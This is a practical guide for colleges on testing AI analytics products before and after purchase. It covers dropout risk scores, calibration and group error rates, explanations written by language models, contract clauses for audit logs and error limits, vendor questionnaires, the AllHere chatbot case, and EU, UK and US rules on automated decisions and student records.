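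From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System that estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they graduated on time. Nearly 97% of students labeled low-risk did, as did 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and just under 70% of those labeled high-risk.

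The labels sorted students by risk, but more than two thirds of the "high-risk" students graduated. By a rough calculation from these rates, the low-risk group contained over a third of the students who did not graduate on time, because it was so large. False alarms can also harm students. A former student who thought her schools had probably considered her high risk objected to such labels in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023): "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them."

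Vendors often summarise such results as an AUC. In Wisconsin, this is the chance that a randomly chosen graduate had a better score than a randomly chosen non-graduate, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An early study of the Wisconsin system put its AUC at 0.86, but the scores that schools received had an AUC of 0.80. Schools may have caused some of the drop by helping the students they were warned about. Even so, buyers should expect a product to do somewhat worse in use than in the vendor's tests.

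### Whether a 35% risk means 35%

A score is calibrated if its percentages match what happens. To check this, staff sort the past cohort into bands by score and compare the average predicted risk in each band with the share of students who left. If a band of 800 students had an average predicted risk of 35%, about 280 should have left, and the actual count would usually be within about 26 of that if the score were calibrated. If only 180 left, the score exaggerates the risk in that band.

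Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. The program that gives every student a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated at the invented college, because 20% of its students leave.

Wisconsin's scores were badly calibrated and consistently understated students' chances of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues considered this harmless for ranking, since students with higher scores did graduate more often. But the size of the error differed between groups. Among students with an 80% graduation rate, the predicted chance was about 35% for White students and about 60% for non-White students. A school that started with the lowest scores would have helped White students first, even though both groups were equally likely to graduate. The college should therefore check calibration separately for each group.

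### Comparing the score with a simple rule

A warning system doesn't need machine learning. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) gives the example of a rule that issues a warning when a student's grade average falls below a set level. A college can test a similar rule in a spreadsheet by flagging the 3,000 students with the lowest first-term grades. If 1,300 of them leave, the model's list of the same length contains only 100 more leavers, and the college has to decide whether that justifies the price. If only 900 leave, the model's list contains 500 more. The model may also find patterns that staff don't know about, which is the main argument for buying one.

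Perdomo and colleagues made a comparison like this in Wisconsin. They trained one model on all the available data, including each student's test scores and attendance, and another only on school and district data, such as size, spending and average maths scores. They then used each model to identify the 11% of about 40,000 test students with the lowest predicted chance of graduating. Of the students identified with the full model, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of those identified with the school and district model.

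The researchers concluded that Wisconsin could have directed help just as effectively without individual scores. This assumes that help works equally well for anyone who isn't almost certain to graduate. On a list of 4,400 students, the full model did find about 300 more who wouldn't graduate than the school-based model did. The school-based model also gives everyone in a district the same score, so it misses struggling students in successful districts. It works in Wisconsin because a few poor urban districts account for so many dropouts, and the researchers warn against assuming the same elsewhere. Within a single college, a rule based on grades or completed credits is a more sensible comparison.

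### Missed students and false alarms by group

A model's errors can be acceptable overall but differ greatly between groups. In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024) used a national survey of 15,244 Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002. They trained four kinds of model on 27 common inputs, including grades and family background, to predict who would earn a bachelor's degree. The models were right about 77% of the time, compared with at most 73% for predicting that everyone would earn one.

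The researchers count a prediction of success as "positive", so their "false positive" is a student whom the model wrongly expected to succeed. The table below gives the results for one of the models in plainer terms. The first column of figures shows the share of students without a degree whom the model expected to earn one, and the second shows the share of students with a degree whom it expected not to earn one.

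| Group | Missed students | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 6% |
| White | 65% | 12% |
| Black | 33% | 19% |
| Hispanic | 28% | 21% |

Which group this harms depends on what the college does with the predictions. If it offers tutoring to flagged students, most of the White and Asian students who need help will get no offer. If it uses them to choose applicants, it will turn away Black and Hispanic applicants who would have graduated more often than White and Asian applicants who would have. The survey data are old, and the main results leave out people with incomplete records, so a college needs its own version of this table.

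Some difference between groups is unavoidable. Suppose a model flags 70% of the students who leave and 20% of those who stay, in two groups of 1,000 students. In one group, 40% of students leave, so the model flags 400 students, of whom 280 (70%) leave. In the other, 10% leave, so it flags 250, of whom only 70 (28%) leave. The error rates are the same in both groups. If the college moved the cut-offs so that the same share of flagged students left in each group, the error rates would no longer match. The college therefore has to choose which error matters more. If flagged students only receive an offer of help, missing a student who leaves is usually the more serious error.

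### Adjusting scores after the fact

Gándara and colleagues also tried four ways of reducing the differences between groups. None eliminated them, though changing how the model learned worked better than altering the data beforehand. A college that buys a finished model usually can't retrain it and can only adjust the scores it produces.

McConvey and colleagues tested six such adjustments. They couldn't experiment on a vendor's model, so they used their own as a stand-in and treated it as sealed. They then measured the results on 42,138 students whose data they had set aside for testing. Like Gándara and colleagues, they use "false positive" for a missed student. The table shows the results for three of the adjustments, again as missed students and false alarms.

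| Adjustment | Students | Missed students, before → after | False alarms, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping predictions to equalise false alarms | Women | 56.1% → 83.7% | 3.4% → 0.2% |
| | Men | 40.6% → 73.4% | 6.9% → 0.5% |
| Correcting predictions for the "disadvantaged" group | International | 56.3% → 77.3% | 1.9% → 1.0% |
| | Domestic | 43.8% → 43.8% | 7.9% → 7.9% |
| Flagging about the same share of each group | International | 56.3% → 8.7% | 1.9% → 50.0% |
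| | Domestic | 43.8% → 16.4% | 7.9% → 37.1% |

The first adjustment nearly closed the gap in false alarms between men and women, which would look good on a dashboard, but it did so by clearing almost everyone, including most of the students who went on to fail or withdraw. In the second, the researchers' version of the method treated international students as disadvantaged because they were the smaller group. The model was already missing more of them, and the correction made this worse. The third caught far more struggling students, but only by flagging about half the college, which is more than its advisers could handle.

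The other three adjustments had smaller effects. One of them also favoured international students by mistake. When the researchers set it to favour domestic students instead, the gap in predicted success narrowed from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points, but the share of struggling domestic students it missed rose from 43.8% to 49.9%. The researchers call the overall pattern "fairness theatre" because the reported measures improve while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

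The study tested a stand-in model at one college, and the researchers don't expect the exact rates to apply elsewhere. The study also counted students who transferred as failures. But a college can easily repeat the check by asking for the number of missed students and false alarms in each group, before and after any adjustment. It should ask for percentages too. The Ontario test data included only 42 students of unknown gender, and the model wrongly flagged 6 of the 18 who succeeded. That is 33%, with an exact 95% interval of 13% to 59%.

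### Whether the predictions help anyone

A prediction that a student will leave college can be accurate but useless. If a model flags 100 students who will certainly leave because their families are moving abroad, it is right every time, but an adviser can do nothing to keep them. A model that flags students who owe the college $500 may be wrong about most of them, but a small grant could keep some of the others enrolled. Dutta (2026) points out in *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* that the strongest predictors are often things a college can't change, such as earlier grades.

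In Wisconsin, a fairly accurate system may have done little good. Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and below the cut-off between moderate and high risk. These students were nearly identical, but the state recommended that schools deal with the high-risk ones first. The high-risk label seemed to raise the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points (95% interval −2 to 12), so it may have had no effect. The state gave schools no firm instructions for acting on the scores, which could be part of the reason. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what help students received.

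Randomised trials of early warning systems in schools have found modest benefits. In one trial, about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states introduced such a system. Perdomo and colleagues report that chronic absence fell slightly after a year and that nothing else changed, but *Unpacking the "Black Box"* reports that the system reduced course failures in the same trial as well.

The largest trial in higher education is Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), which began in 2016 at 11 large US public universities. Researchers randomly assigned 10,946 low-income or first-generation students to either the usual advising or the usual advising plus a dedicated adviser, who planned the student's degree with them and got in touch when an alert suggested trouble. Most of these advisers started with 150 students or fewer. After six years, 70% of each group had graduated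 (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023, *MAAPS Advising Experiment*).

Georgia State University, which had designed the programme, did better. There, 68% of the students with a dedicated adviser graduated, compared with 61% of the others. Nearly all of the difference was among Black students, of whom 70% graduated with a dedicated adviser and 55% without one. At the University of California, Riverside, however, the share of students who had graduated or were still enrolled was 5 percentage points lower among those with dedicated advisers.

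These two results could be due to chance. The researchers tested two outcomes at each of 11 universities and counted a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time, so they could expect about two significant results even if the programme had no effect anywhere. Georgia State's result is still the more believable of the two, because chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time, and the result for Black students held up after a correction for multiple comparisons.

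There are also good reasons why the programme might have worked only at Georgia State. The university ran it for six years, while the others ran it for three. Georgia State already had centralised advising and good alert tools, but a few universities had no working alert system for the first half of the programme. At four universities, between a third and half of the students hadn't met their new adviser in person by the end of the second year. The University Innovation Alliance's *Proactive Advising* had reported significant results at three campuses as of fall 2019, so a buyer should ask how long students were tracked in any success story.

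The main evidence for these systems comes from Georgia State. Since 2012 it has checked more than 40,000 undergraduates every day against about 800 risk factors, and it reports that the alerts have led to more than 250,000 meetings with advisers. No team of advisers could watch that many records unaided. Graduation rates rose, and gaps between racial and income groups narrowed sharply. But Georgia State also hired more advisers, so that students heard from someone within about 48 hours, and gave small grants to students with unpaid balances. Dutta, who favours such systems, calls the model "the smallest part of the system". MAAPS can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of extra advising either, because the students with alerts also got more of an adviser's time.

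### What advisers add

Advisers in the Georgia State trial logged what they did at each meeting. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, used these logs to look for signs that advisers knew things that weren't available to an algorithm. They paired students whose records at enrolment were nearly identical and tested whether an adviser's actions, such as recommending a schedule, were linked to later results in a way the records couldn't explain. Five of the 20 kinds of action showed such a link, and these made up 67% of the advisers' actions (5,615 of 8,385).

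The advisers' notes make the idea plausible. One adviser learned that a student's medical condition ruled out long walks and found classes that were close together. But an action can pass the test for other reasons. For example, students who already plan to return are more likely to ask for a schedule. The pairing also left out grades earned after enrolment, which a working alert system would normally use, so some of what the advisers seemed to know may have come from grades they could see.

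Three of the five kinds of action were linked to worse results, including warning students about problems with progress towards their degree. The warnings probably didn't cause the worse results, because advisers would have given them to students already in trouble. A college that only compares students who received help with those who didn't can therefore wrongly conclude that its help does harm.

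It is also easy to credit a warning system with an improvement it didn't cause. Purdue University reported better retention among students whose courses used its Course Signals warning system. Critics replied that students who stay longer take more courses, and so more courses that use the system, whether or not it helps them.

### When advising changes the outcome

Advisers who act on a score can make it look wrong. Suppose they call all 3,000 flagged students at the invented college and persuade 280 of the 1,400 who would otherwise have left to stay. Only 1,120 flagged students then leave, so the share of flags that look correct drops from 47% to 37%, and the model's accuracy drops from 78% to about 75%, because the advising worked. If a vendor refits the model on these records, the new version may also underestimate the risk for students like the 280 who stayed only because someone called.

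Acting on a prediction can also make it seem more accurate than it was. If a college gives less support to students predicted to leave, more of them will leave.

To test accuracy without this problem, the college can use a cohort from before anyone saw the scores. If no such cohort exists, it can have the software store scores for a term without showing them to advisers, who advise students as usual.

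Testing whether the calls help requires a comparison group. Suppose advisers have time to call only 1,500 of the 3,000 flagged students. If the college picks the 1,500 by lottery, after setting aside urgent cases, it can compare the two halves fairly. If 42% of the students chosen for calls leave and 47% of the others do, the difference is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. With only 150 students in each half, the margin would be about 11 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance. The college should include everyone it meant to call in the called group, even those who never answered, because students who answer may have been more likely to stay anyway.

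A college that doesn't want a lottery can introduce the system in a few departments at a time, in random order, and compare them with the departments that don't have it yet. It can also compare students just above and below a cut-off, as in Wisconsin, but this uses only a small part of the data. The Wisconsin estimate used 1,888 students, and its interval was still 14 points wide.

All of these comparisons test calls prompted by the score, not the score itself. To find out whether the score adds anything, the college can give two groups of advisers the same number of students and the same amount of time, and show the scores to only one group.

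### Checking the reasons given for a score

Some products add a written explanation, such as "at risk because of falling attendance". If a language model wrote it, the word "hallucination" does apply to its errors. Staff can check an explanation against the list of inputs the predictive model used. The Ontario model used only information from enrolment, so any explanation of its scores that mentioned missed classes would be false.

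If the reason is on the list, staff next check the value in the student's record on the date of the score. Then they check whether it made much difference. In a logistic regression, each input moves the total z by

weight × (student's value − average value)

Suppose that grade average has a weight of 0.8 and credits attempted a weight of 0.05. A student's grade average of 2.4, compared with the typical 3.1, lowers z by 0.56. Attempting 12 credits instead of the typical 15 lowers it by only 0.15. An explanation that gave the light course load as the main reason would be wrong, even though the student did attempt only 12 credits.

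Many models, including those in Wisconsin and Ontario, combine hundreds of decision trees and have no single weight for each input. If the contract allows it, staff can instead change one value in a copy of the record and score it again. If raising the grade average to 3.1 barely changes the score, low grades probably weren't the main reason, though overlapping inputs can hide each other's effects.

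The hardest errors to notice are explanations that cite something true about the student that didn't affect the score. If an adviser's note mentions money trouble, a language model given the note may cite money trouble as the reason for a high risk score, even though the risk model wasn't given the note. The adviser may well be right to ask the student about money, but if the student asks about the score, the college can't give money trouble as the reason.

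## Contract terms and laws that make checking possible

If the vendor allows it, a college can change one value in a student's record and score it again in seconds. The researchers in Ontario couldn't experiment on a vendor's model, so they had to build their own. Most of the other tests also depend on something the vendor controls, and a college has the most leverage to ask for it before signing the contract.

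### The access each test needs

| Test | Access needed | What the contract should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key, repeated questions, planted students | A separate copy of the product that staff can load with frozen or invented records | A test copy of the current version, before purchase and throughout the contract, with enough questions included for repeat runs |
| Random sample of past answers | The audit trail, including questions the software declined or failed to answer | Export on request, in a format that ordinary software can open |
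| Recomputing one figure | The query that actually ran | Display of the query with each answer, and a stored copy |
| Comment themes and summaries | Every comment's labels and scores, and the comments behind each statement | Export of all comments, including those without a theme |
| Risk scores | Scores for a past cohort, the list of inputs, and which students the vendor used to fit the model | Scoring of old records as they stood on a given date, and of altered copies |
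| Retesting after a change | Knowledge that something has changed | 30 days' written notice of changes to the language model, its instructions, the risk model or any threshold |
| Test by an outsider | Permission to let someone else use the product and report the results | The right to choose a tester, and to publish after the vendor has had time to reply |

Buyers easily overlook the last two rows. A vendor may add AI to a product without telling its customers, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *AI Procurement in Higher Education*, which draws on interviews with 12 technology and procurement leaders at US institutions. If another company supplies the language model, the vendor may get little warning of changes, but it can promise to tell customers as soon as it knows.

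Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results without the vendor's consent. Lawyers call this a DeWitt clause, after a computer scientist who published a comparison of database software in the 1980s that Oracle objected to. A college that agrees to such a clause may find that a product is often wrong and be unable to warn other colleges.

### Sample wording for two clauses

A lawyer would need to adapt both of these clauses, and the numbers are only examples. The first covers the audit trail:

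> For every question put to the Product, including any it declines or fails to answer, the Vendor shall record the date and time, the full text of the question and answer, the query or steps that ran, and the versions of the data, the Product and each AI model used. The Vendor shall keep these records for three years and deliver them to the College within ten working days of a request. The College may share them with a tester who has agreed in writing to keep them confidential.

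The list of log contents matters because a vendor can truthfully say that it keeps logs and still be unable to supply an old answer. Wolfia publishes a template reply for vendors whose customers ask about logging. In it, the vendor answers "Yes" and says that it logs the user, the time, the model version and the outcome, but keeps the text of questions and answers out of the long-term record. Leaving out the text helps protect privacy, since it may name students. But an analyst who wants to know in June what the software told the dean in March would find a record of the exchange without the answer. A vendor that doesn't want to store the text can send the records to the college's own systems each night.

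The second clause sets an error rate and a remedy:

> An answer is wrong if it contains a figure that falls outside the agreed rounding or departs from the College's written definitions, or a statement that the College's records do not support. Errors already in the College's records do not count. Once a year the College may draw 400 answers at random from the audit trail, no more than one from any conversation, and have two analysts check them. An independent tester shall settle any result the Vendor disputes. If 14 or more answers are wrong, the Vendor shall correct the causes within 30 days and pay for a test of 400 new answers. If 14 or more of those are wrong, the College may end the contract and recover that year's fees. This clause overrides any general disclaimer or limit on liability.

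The threshold of 14 errors is based on an error limit of 2%. If exactly 2% of all answers are wrong, a sample of 400 will contain 8 errors on average, and 14 or more only about 3% of the time. A vendor that keeps to the limit is therefore unlikely to trigger the remedy by chance. The college bears more of the risk, because a sample from a product with a true error rate of 4% would fall below the threshold 27% of the time.

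The college could instead require the vendor to prove that the error rate is below 2%. The 95% upper bound falls below 2% only if the sample has 3 errors or fewer, and even a product with a true rate of 1% would meet that limit only 43% of the time. Few vendors would sign such a clause. A sample with 4 to 13 errors doesn't establish whether the rate is above or below 2%, so the parties might agree to check another 400 answers in that case, with a new threshold for the combined sample.

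The contract also needs a separate cap on how often the system refuses questions whose answers are in the records. A refund goes to the college, so it does not help a student who lost a scholarship because of a wrong answer.

### Why vendors refuse, and what they may accept

Technology leaders told EDUCAUSE Review that they wanted assurances of consistent quality and accuracy. EDUCAUSE Review adds that accuracy may be very hard to prove and that vendors may be very reluctant to try. Vendors have some good reasons for being reluctant.

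*Trade secrets.* Most tests in the table need the software's answers and queries, not its code. A risk model is harder to test because its weights may be what the vendor is selling. An independent tester can sign a confidentiality agreement, examine the weights and publish only the findings. But the agreement has to let the tester rerun the calculation. In Houston, the teachers' expert saw more of the code than the teachers did and still couldn't reproduce a score.

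A list of table names and queries would help an intruder, and a vendor may worry that a tester will overload the live system. An isolated test copy addresses most of these security concerns. The tester can also work on the vendor's premises or through a monitored connection, as long as the vendor's staff don't see the answer key.

Providing a test copy takes staff time, and each question uses paid computing. A contract can limit this cost by setting a fixed allowance of test questions. An allowance of 1,000 would be enough for one round of 300 questions asked three times each, plus 100 planted-record and rewording tests. The college can offer to pay for more at cost.

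The vendor may have fitted its model to records from several colleges, and it can't show one college another's records. It can still tell a college which of that college's students had their records used, and testing the model on the college's own past students doesn't require other colleges' records.

Vendors also object that wrong answers are often the college's fault because nobody wrote down the definitions. This objection is fair when the college never defined a term, and the parties can agree to count those answers separately until the college defines it. But the objection is a poor reason to refuse a test, since the test would find the missing definitions.

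The right to publish test results is usually the last term in dispute. Giving the vendor 30 days to read the report and attach a reply protects it from careless testers, and is much better than letting it veto publication. If the vendor still refuses access of any kind, the college can buy the product for draft charts and for figures that an analyst will recompute anyway, but it has no basis for using the scores to decide which students advisers call.

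### Testing jointly with other colleges

A small college negotiating alone may not get any of these clauses. The people EDUCAUSE Review interviewed thought that vendors favoured large institutions for the money and famous ones for the publicity, and that small colleges could have trouble getting a vendor's attention. Many vendors also negotiate prices and terms separately with each customer, under confidentiality agreements that stop customers from comparing them. A useful first request is therefore an exception to confidentiality that lets the college share its contract terms and test results with other educational institutions.

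Colleges that use the same product can then divide the work. Suppose five of them agree on a list of question types, such as first-year retention and average credit load, and on what counts as an error. Each college draws 60 answers from its audit trail and checks them against its own records. This takes each college five hours, while one college checking all 300 answers would need 25. The colleges split the tester's fee and share their counts, but no student records leave any college.

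If nobody finds an error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the five colleges' combined error rate. The bound for each college is still about 5%, because each has checked only 60 answers. The difference matters when error rates vary between colleges. Nine errors in 300 answers is 3%, but if eight came from one college, 13% of that college's sampled answers were wrong, perhaps because its semantic layer is out of date. The group should publish the results for each college, using numbers in place of names if necessary.

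A state system or purchasing consortium can also make the clauses a condition of buying. Six UK universities cooperated on this scale when they helped Explorance with its National Student Survey model, though they weren't testing the product independently.

### What questionnaires and certificates cover

Many US colleges already send vendors a long questionnaire before buying. The best known is the *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* (HECVAT) from EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education. In this single form, a vendor describes its standards for cybersecurity, privacy, accessibility and compliance. Colleges may use and modify the current version, 4.1.6, free of charge.

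Version 4 of the HECVAT, released in February 2025, added questions about AI. These questions draw on six frameworks, most of them about security. Question AISC-03 is about whether the vendor logs who used the AI features, when and for what, according to *AI Feature Audit Logging Requirements*, a third-party guide from HECVAT Pro. A vendor that followed Wolfia's template could probably answer yes. The form is still worth sending, because the vendor's answers can reveal that a product contains a language model or sends student data to another company. *HECVAT 4*, in EDUCAUSE Review, explains that a vendor completes the form once a year and can give every customer the same copy. A college should therefore check the form's date against the product's latest changes.

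The HECVAT also produces a score, which is easy to mistake for a measure of accuracy. The classroom-quiz company Socrative reports results of 89%, 92% and 83% in Craciun's *Vendor Assessment (HECVAT)*. The workbook calculated these percentages from Socrative's own responses. They rate the company's security, privacy and technology practices, and calculating them didn't require testing the product's answers. A tool could score 100% and still give the wrong retention rate.

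Unlike questionnaire answers, certificates are usually based on evidence that an outside assessor has reviewed, but the assessor reviews only what the certificate covers. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers how an organisation manages information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how it manages its AI work. HITRUST, which certifies the security of AI systems, lists "confabulation", another word for hallucination, among the threats a vendor should have safeguards against, along with poisoned training data and stolen models. A buyer would still need to ask how many wrong answers get past those safeguards. The Cloud Security Alliance advises customers to read a provider's report or certificate for gaps that matter to their own use. For AI analytics, the largest gap will often be the missing error rate.

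Colleges may modify the HECVAT, so they can add their own questions about accuracy. Staff can mark items as non-negotiable in the institution's part of the form, and the contents of the audit trail would be a good item to mark.

### AllHere in Los Angeles

A security form would also be a poor way for a district to learn that a vendor is about to collapse. In February 2023 the Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the US, asked for bids to build a chatbot called Ed. It was meant to answer families' questions in several languages about grades, buses and tests, and to improve attendance and academic results. The district chose AllHere, a Boston start-up best known for a system that sent text messages about attendance. The contract was worth up to $6 million over five years, according to Education Week.

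About 1,000 students tried Ed before the district unveiled it in March 2024, 13 months after the request. The district then opened it to 55,000 more and planned to include everyone by autumn. The Associated Press' *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search* (2026) reports that within about three months, AllHere had furloughed most of its staff, founder and chief executive Joanna Smith-Griffin had left, and the district had dropped the company after paying it $3 million. A former AllHere engineer had warned officials that the chatbot was breaking the district's privacy rules. AllHere filed for bankruptcy later that summer.

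In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024). The indictment alleges that she told investors AllHere had earned about $3.7 million in 2020 from 92 customers, when the company had earned about $11,000 that year and never had more than 31 clients. Law360's *AI School Tech Founder Stole $10M From Investors, DOJ Says* lists New York, Atlanta and Boston among the school systems she allegedly claimed falsely as clients.

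These allegations are about what investors heard. They don't show what the district was told or how accurate Ed was, but they do show which checks would have been worth making. A buyer can ask for audited accounts and call the districts a vendor names. It should look up the phone numbers itself, because prosecutors also allege that Smith-Griffin set up a fake email address in the name of a real financial consultant (EdWeek Market Brief, 2024). A business officer at a Texas district told Education Week that buyers should also ask for references from similar projects and a demonstration of similar tools. AllHere might have struggled to provide either, because its main product sent text messages.

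The district had some excuse for missing the problem, since *Time* magazine had ranked AllHere 74th among the 250 top education technology companies for 2024, and investors with millions of dollars at stake allegedly missed it too. Paying in stages, with each payment due only after the product passed a test, would have limited the loss even if every reference had checked out. The district said that Ed "belongs" to it, but owning the software is of limited use once the people who could run it have left.

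Smith-Griffin pleaded not guilty in December 2024, according to Inner City Press (2024), and was in talks with prosecutors the following April about resolving the case. NBC News' *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns, months after FBI raid* (2026) reported that the case was still open in June 2026. Alberto Carvalho, the superintendent who had championed Ed, resigned that month, four months after the FBI searched his home and office. *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation* (Blume, 2026) reported that investigators were looking at his dealings with one or more contractors. Carvalho denied wrongdoing and had not been charged.

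### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, will eventually require vendors to supply some of what a tester needs. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. In education, Annex III defines these as systems used to decide admission or assign people to institutions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating in tests. Some AI analytics products fit this list better than others.

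| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scoring applicants to decide whom to admit | Yes |
| Using a score to place students in a basic or advanced programme | Yes |
| Risk score that prompts an adviser to call | Unclear. The list does not name dropout prediction, but it includes evaluating learning outcomes to steer a student's learning. |
| Summary of student comments for a dean | Usually not. Evaluating staff performance is on the list under employment, so software intended for appraising lecturers may qualify. |
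| Retention rate for an accreditor | No |

A vendor can argue that a listed use is not high-risk because the software only does a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles individuals, as risk scores do. Under Article 25, an institution that takes a system sold for ordinary purposes and puts it to a high-risk use legally becomes its provider, with the provider's duties. This could happen to a college that used a general query tool to choose applicants.

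Providers of high-risk systems must design them to log events automatically, and must state in the instructions for use how accurate the systems are and how they measured that accuracy. Institutions that use the systems must assign trained people to oversee them, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when a system helps to make decisions about them. Public institutions must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it.

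None of these duties are in force yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Products already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Even then, a college will still need its own test, because providers of educational systems assess their own compliance with the Act, without an outside body, and choose which accuracy figures are relevant. The logs need not contain the full text of every answer. ISO/IEC (2025) have drafted a standard for AI logging, with publication expected in June 2027. A three-year contract signed now will run well past the new deadline, so it should commit the vendor to meeting the Act's duties when they begin and to the college's own clauses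 until then.

### Decisions made by software alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human review and contest the decision.

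In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it. The ruling narrows a vendor's defence that it only supplies a score and the college decides. If a committee withdraws scholarships from nearly everyone a product flags, Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply, even if the committee's members sign the decisions.

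In February 2025, the court ruled on trade secrets in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. A college therefore needs a contract that obliges the vendor to help it explain a result, or it may owe a student an explanation that it can't give.

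The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may use software alone to make most decisions with significant effects on people, if they tell the person affected, offer human review and provide a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

These rights help a person challenge an individual decision, but they don't require a vendor to measure its error rate. They are also little help in challenging a wrong retention figure, because it isn't about any particular student.

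### Sharing US student records with a tester

In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally requires a student's consent, or a parent's for younger pupils, before a school or college discloses identifiable education records. Exceptions in the regulations (34 CFR Part 99) can allow disclosure to a tester without that consent.

The most useful FERPA exception treats a contractor as a "school official". Under section 99.31(a)(1), the tester must do work that the college would otherwise give to its own employees, and must need the records to do it. The college must directly control how the tester uses and keeps the records, and the tester may not use them for anything else or pass them on without authority. The college's annual notice to students must also define "school official" broadly enough to include such contractors, and the college should check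 this before sharing the records.

Another exception covers studies done for the college to develop or validate "predictive tests", administer student aid, or improve instruction. It requires a written agreement that states the study's purpose, scope and duration, the records involved, and when the tester will destroy them. Testing an early warning system might qualify, but it isn't clear that a risk score counts as a predictive test, so the contractor exception is probably safer for routine checks.

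FERPA doesn't restrict records that no longer identify anyone, but removing names is rarely enough. If a nursing programme has only one student from Iceland, for example, that detail could identify the student. The college has to consider what a reader could work out from the remaining details and from anything it has already released. The same applies to published test results that break errors down by small groups. State laws may add further limits, particularly for schools. For a first trial, it is simplest to fill the test copy entirely with invented students, whose records FERPA doesn't cover.

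## Checking after the software is in use

Even a good test result goes out of date, because after purchase the vendor updates the software, the college changes its records, and staff ask questions that nobody asked during the trial.

Changes made by the vendor are the hardest to notice. Two members of Rowan University's data staff warn in EDUCAUSE Review's *When AI Meets Data* that software can start interpreting a query differently overnight because of a model update. A contract can require the vendor to announce updates, but staff still won't know which answers have changed.

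The college's own changes can do as much damage. Suppose the registrar introduces a new code for medical withdrawals in January. A query that excludes only students with the old withdrawal codes will now count those with the new code as enrolled, although it was correct in December. Adding or splitting tables can also cause errors. In *EvoSchema* (2026), a test of query-writing software on altered databases, one set-up's score for choosing the right tables fell from 90 to 58 when tables were added and to 72 when tables were split. Renaming tables made almost no difference. In another set-up, added tables barely mattered either, so a college can't tell how its own product will react without testing it.

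New questions are harder to foresee. Rowan built a chatbot for finding courses, and users asked it which professors gave good grades and what next year's enrolment would be. A test on course times would not have shown how the software handled those questions.

### A weekly routine and its cost

A small college can do most of this checking with one analyst working a few hours a week. The figures below assume 48 working weeks a year.

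| Task | How often | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun a 50-question answer key | After each change, perhaps 8 times a year, at 2 hours each | 16 |
| Check 25 random answers from the audit trail | Weekly, at 12 minutes each, or 5 hours | 240 |
| Log and sort the errors that staff report | Weekly, half an hour | 24 |
| Total | | 280 |

That is seven weeks of full-time work, or $14,000 if an analyst's time costs $50 an hour. The college should add this cost to the price of the product when comparing bids.

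Twelve minutes per answer, compared with five in the purchase sample, leaves time to look up a definition, write a separate query and record the result. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) reports an experiment in which people who knew SQL took 10.5 minutes on average to answer a question by hand, so twelve minutes is realistic for anything but simple counts.

At 25 answers a week, the analyst will have checked 300 after 12 weeks. If all 300 are right, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%, but only for the answers given in those weeks. If the vendor changes the model after week 8, the first 200 checks apply only to the old version, and the other 100, if all are right, give an upper bound of 3% for the new one. A college that can spare only two hours a week would need 30 weeks to check 300 answers, and the software would probably change before then. Such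 a college might do better to allow fewer uses of the software.

When staff rerun the answer key, they should compare individual answers as well as the total. The score can stay at 46 out of 50 even if an update fixed three answers and broke three others. The analyst also has to update the key whenever the college changes a definition, or answers that correctly use the new definition will count as errors. Vendors sometimes change their software unannounced, so it is sensible to rerun the key every three months even if staff haven't noticed a change.

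This routine suits a tool that answers questions. Risk scores need checking each term, once outcomes are known, and comment labels need checking on a fresh sample after each survey.

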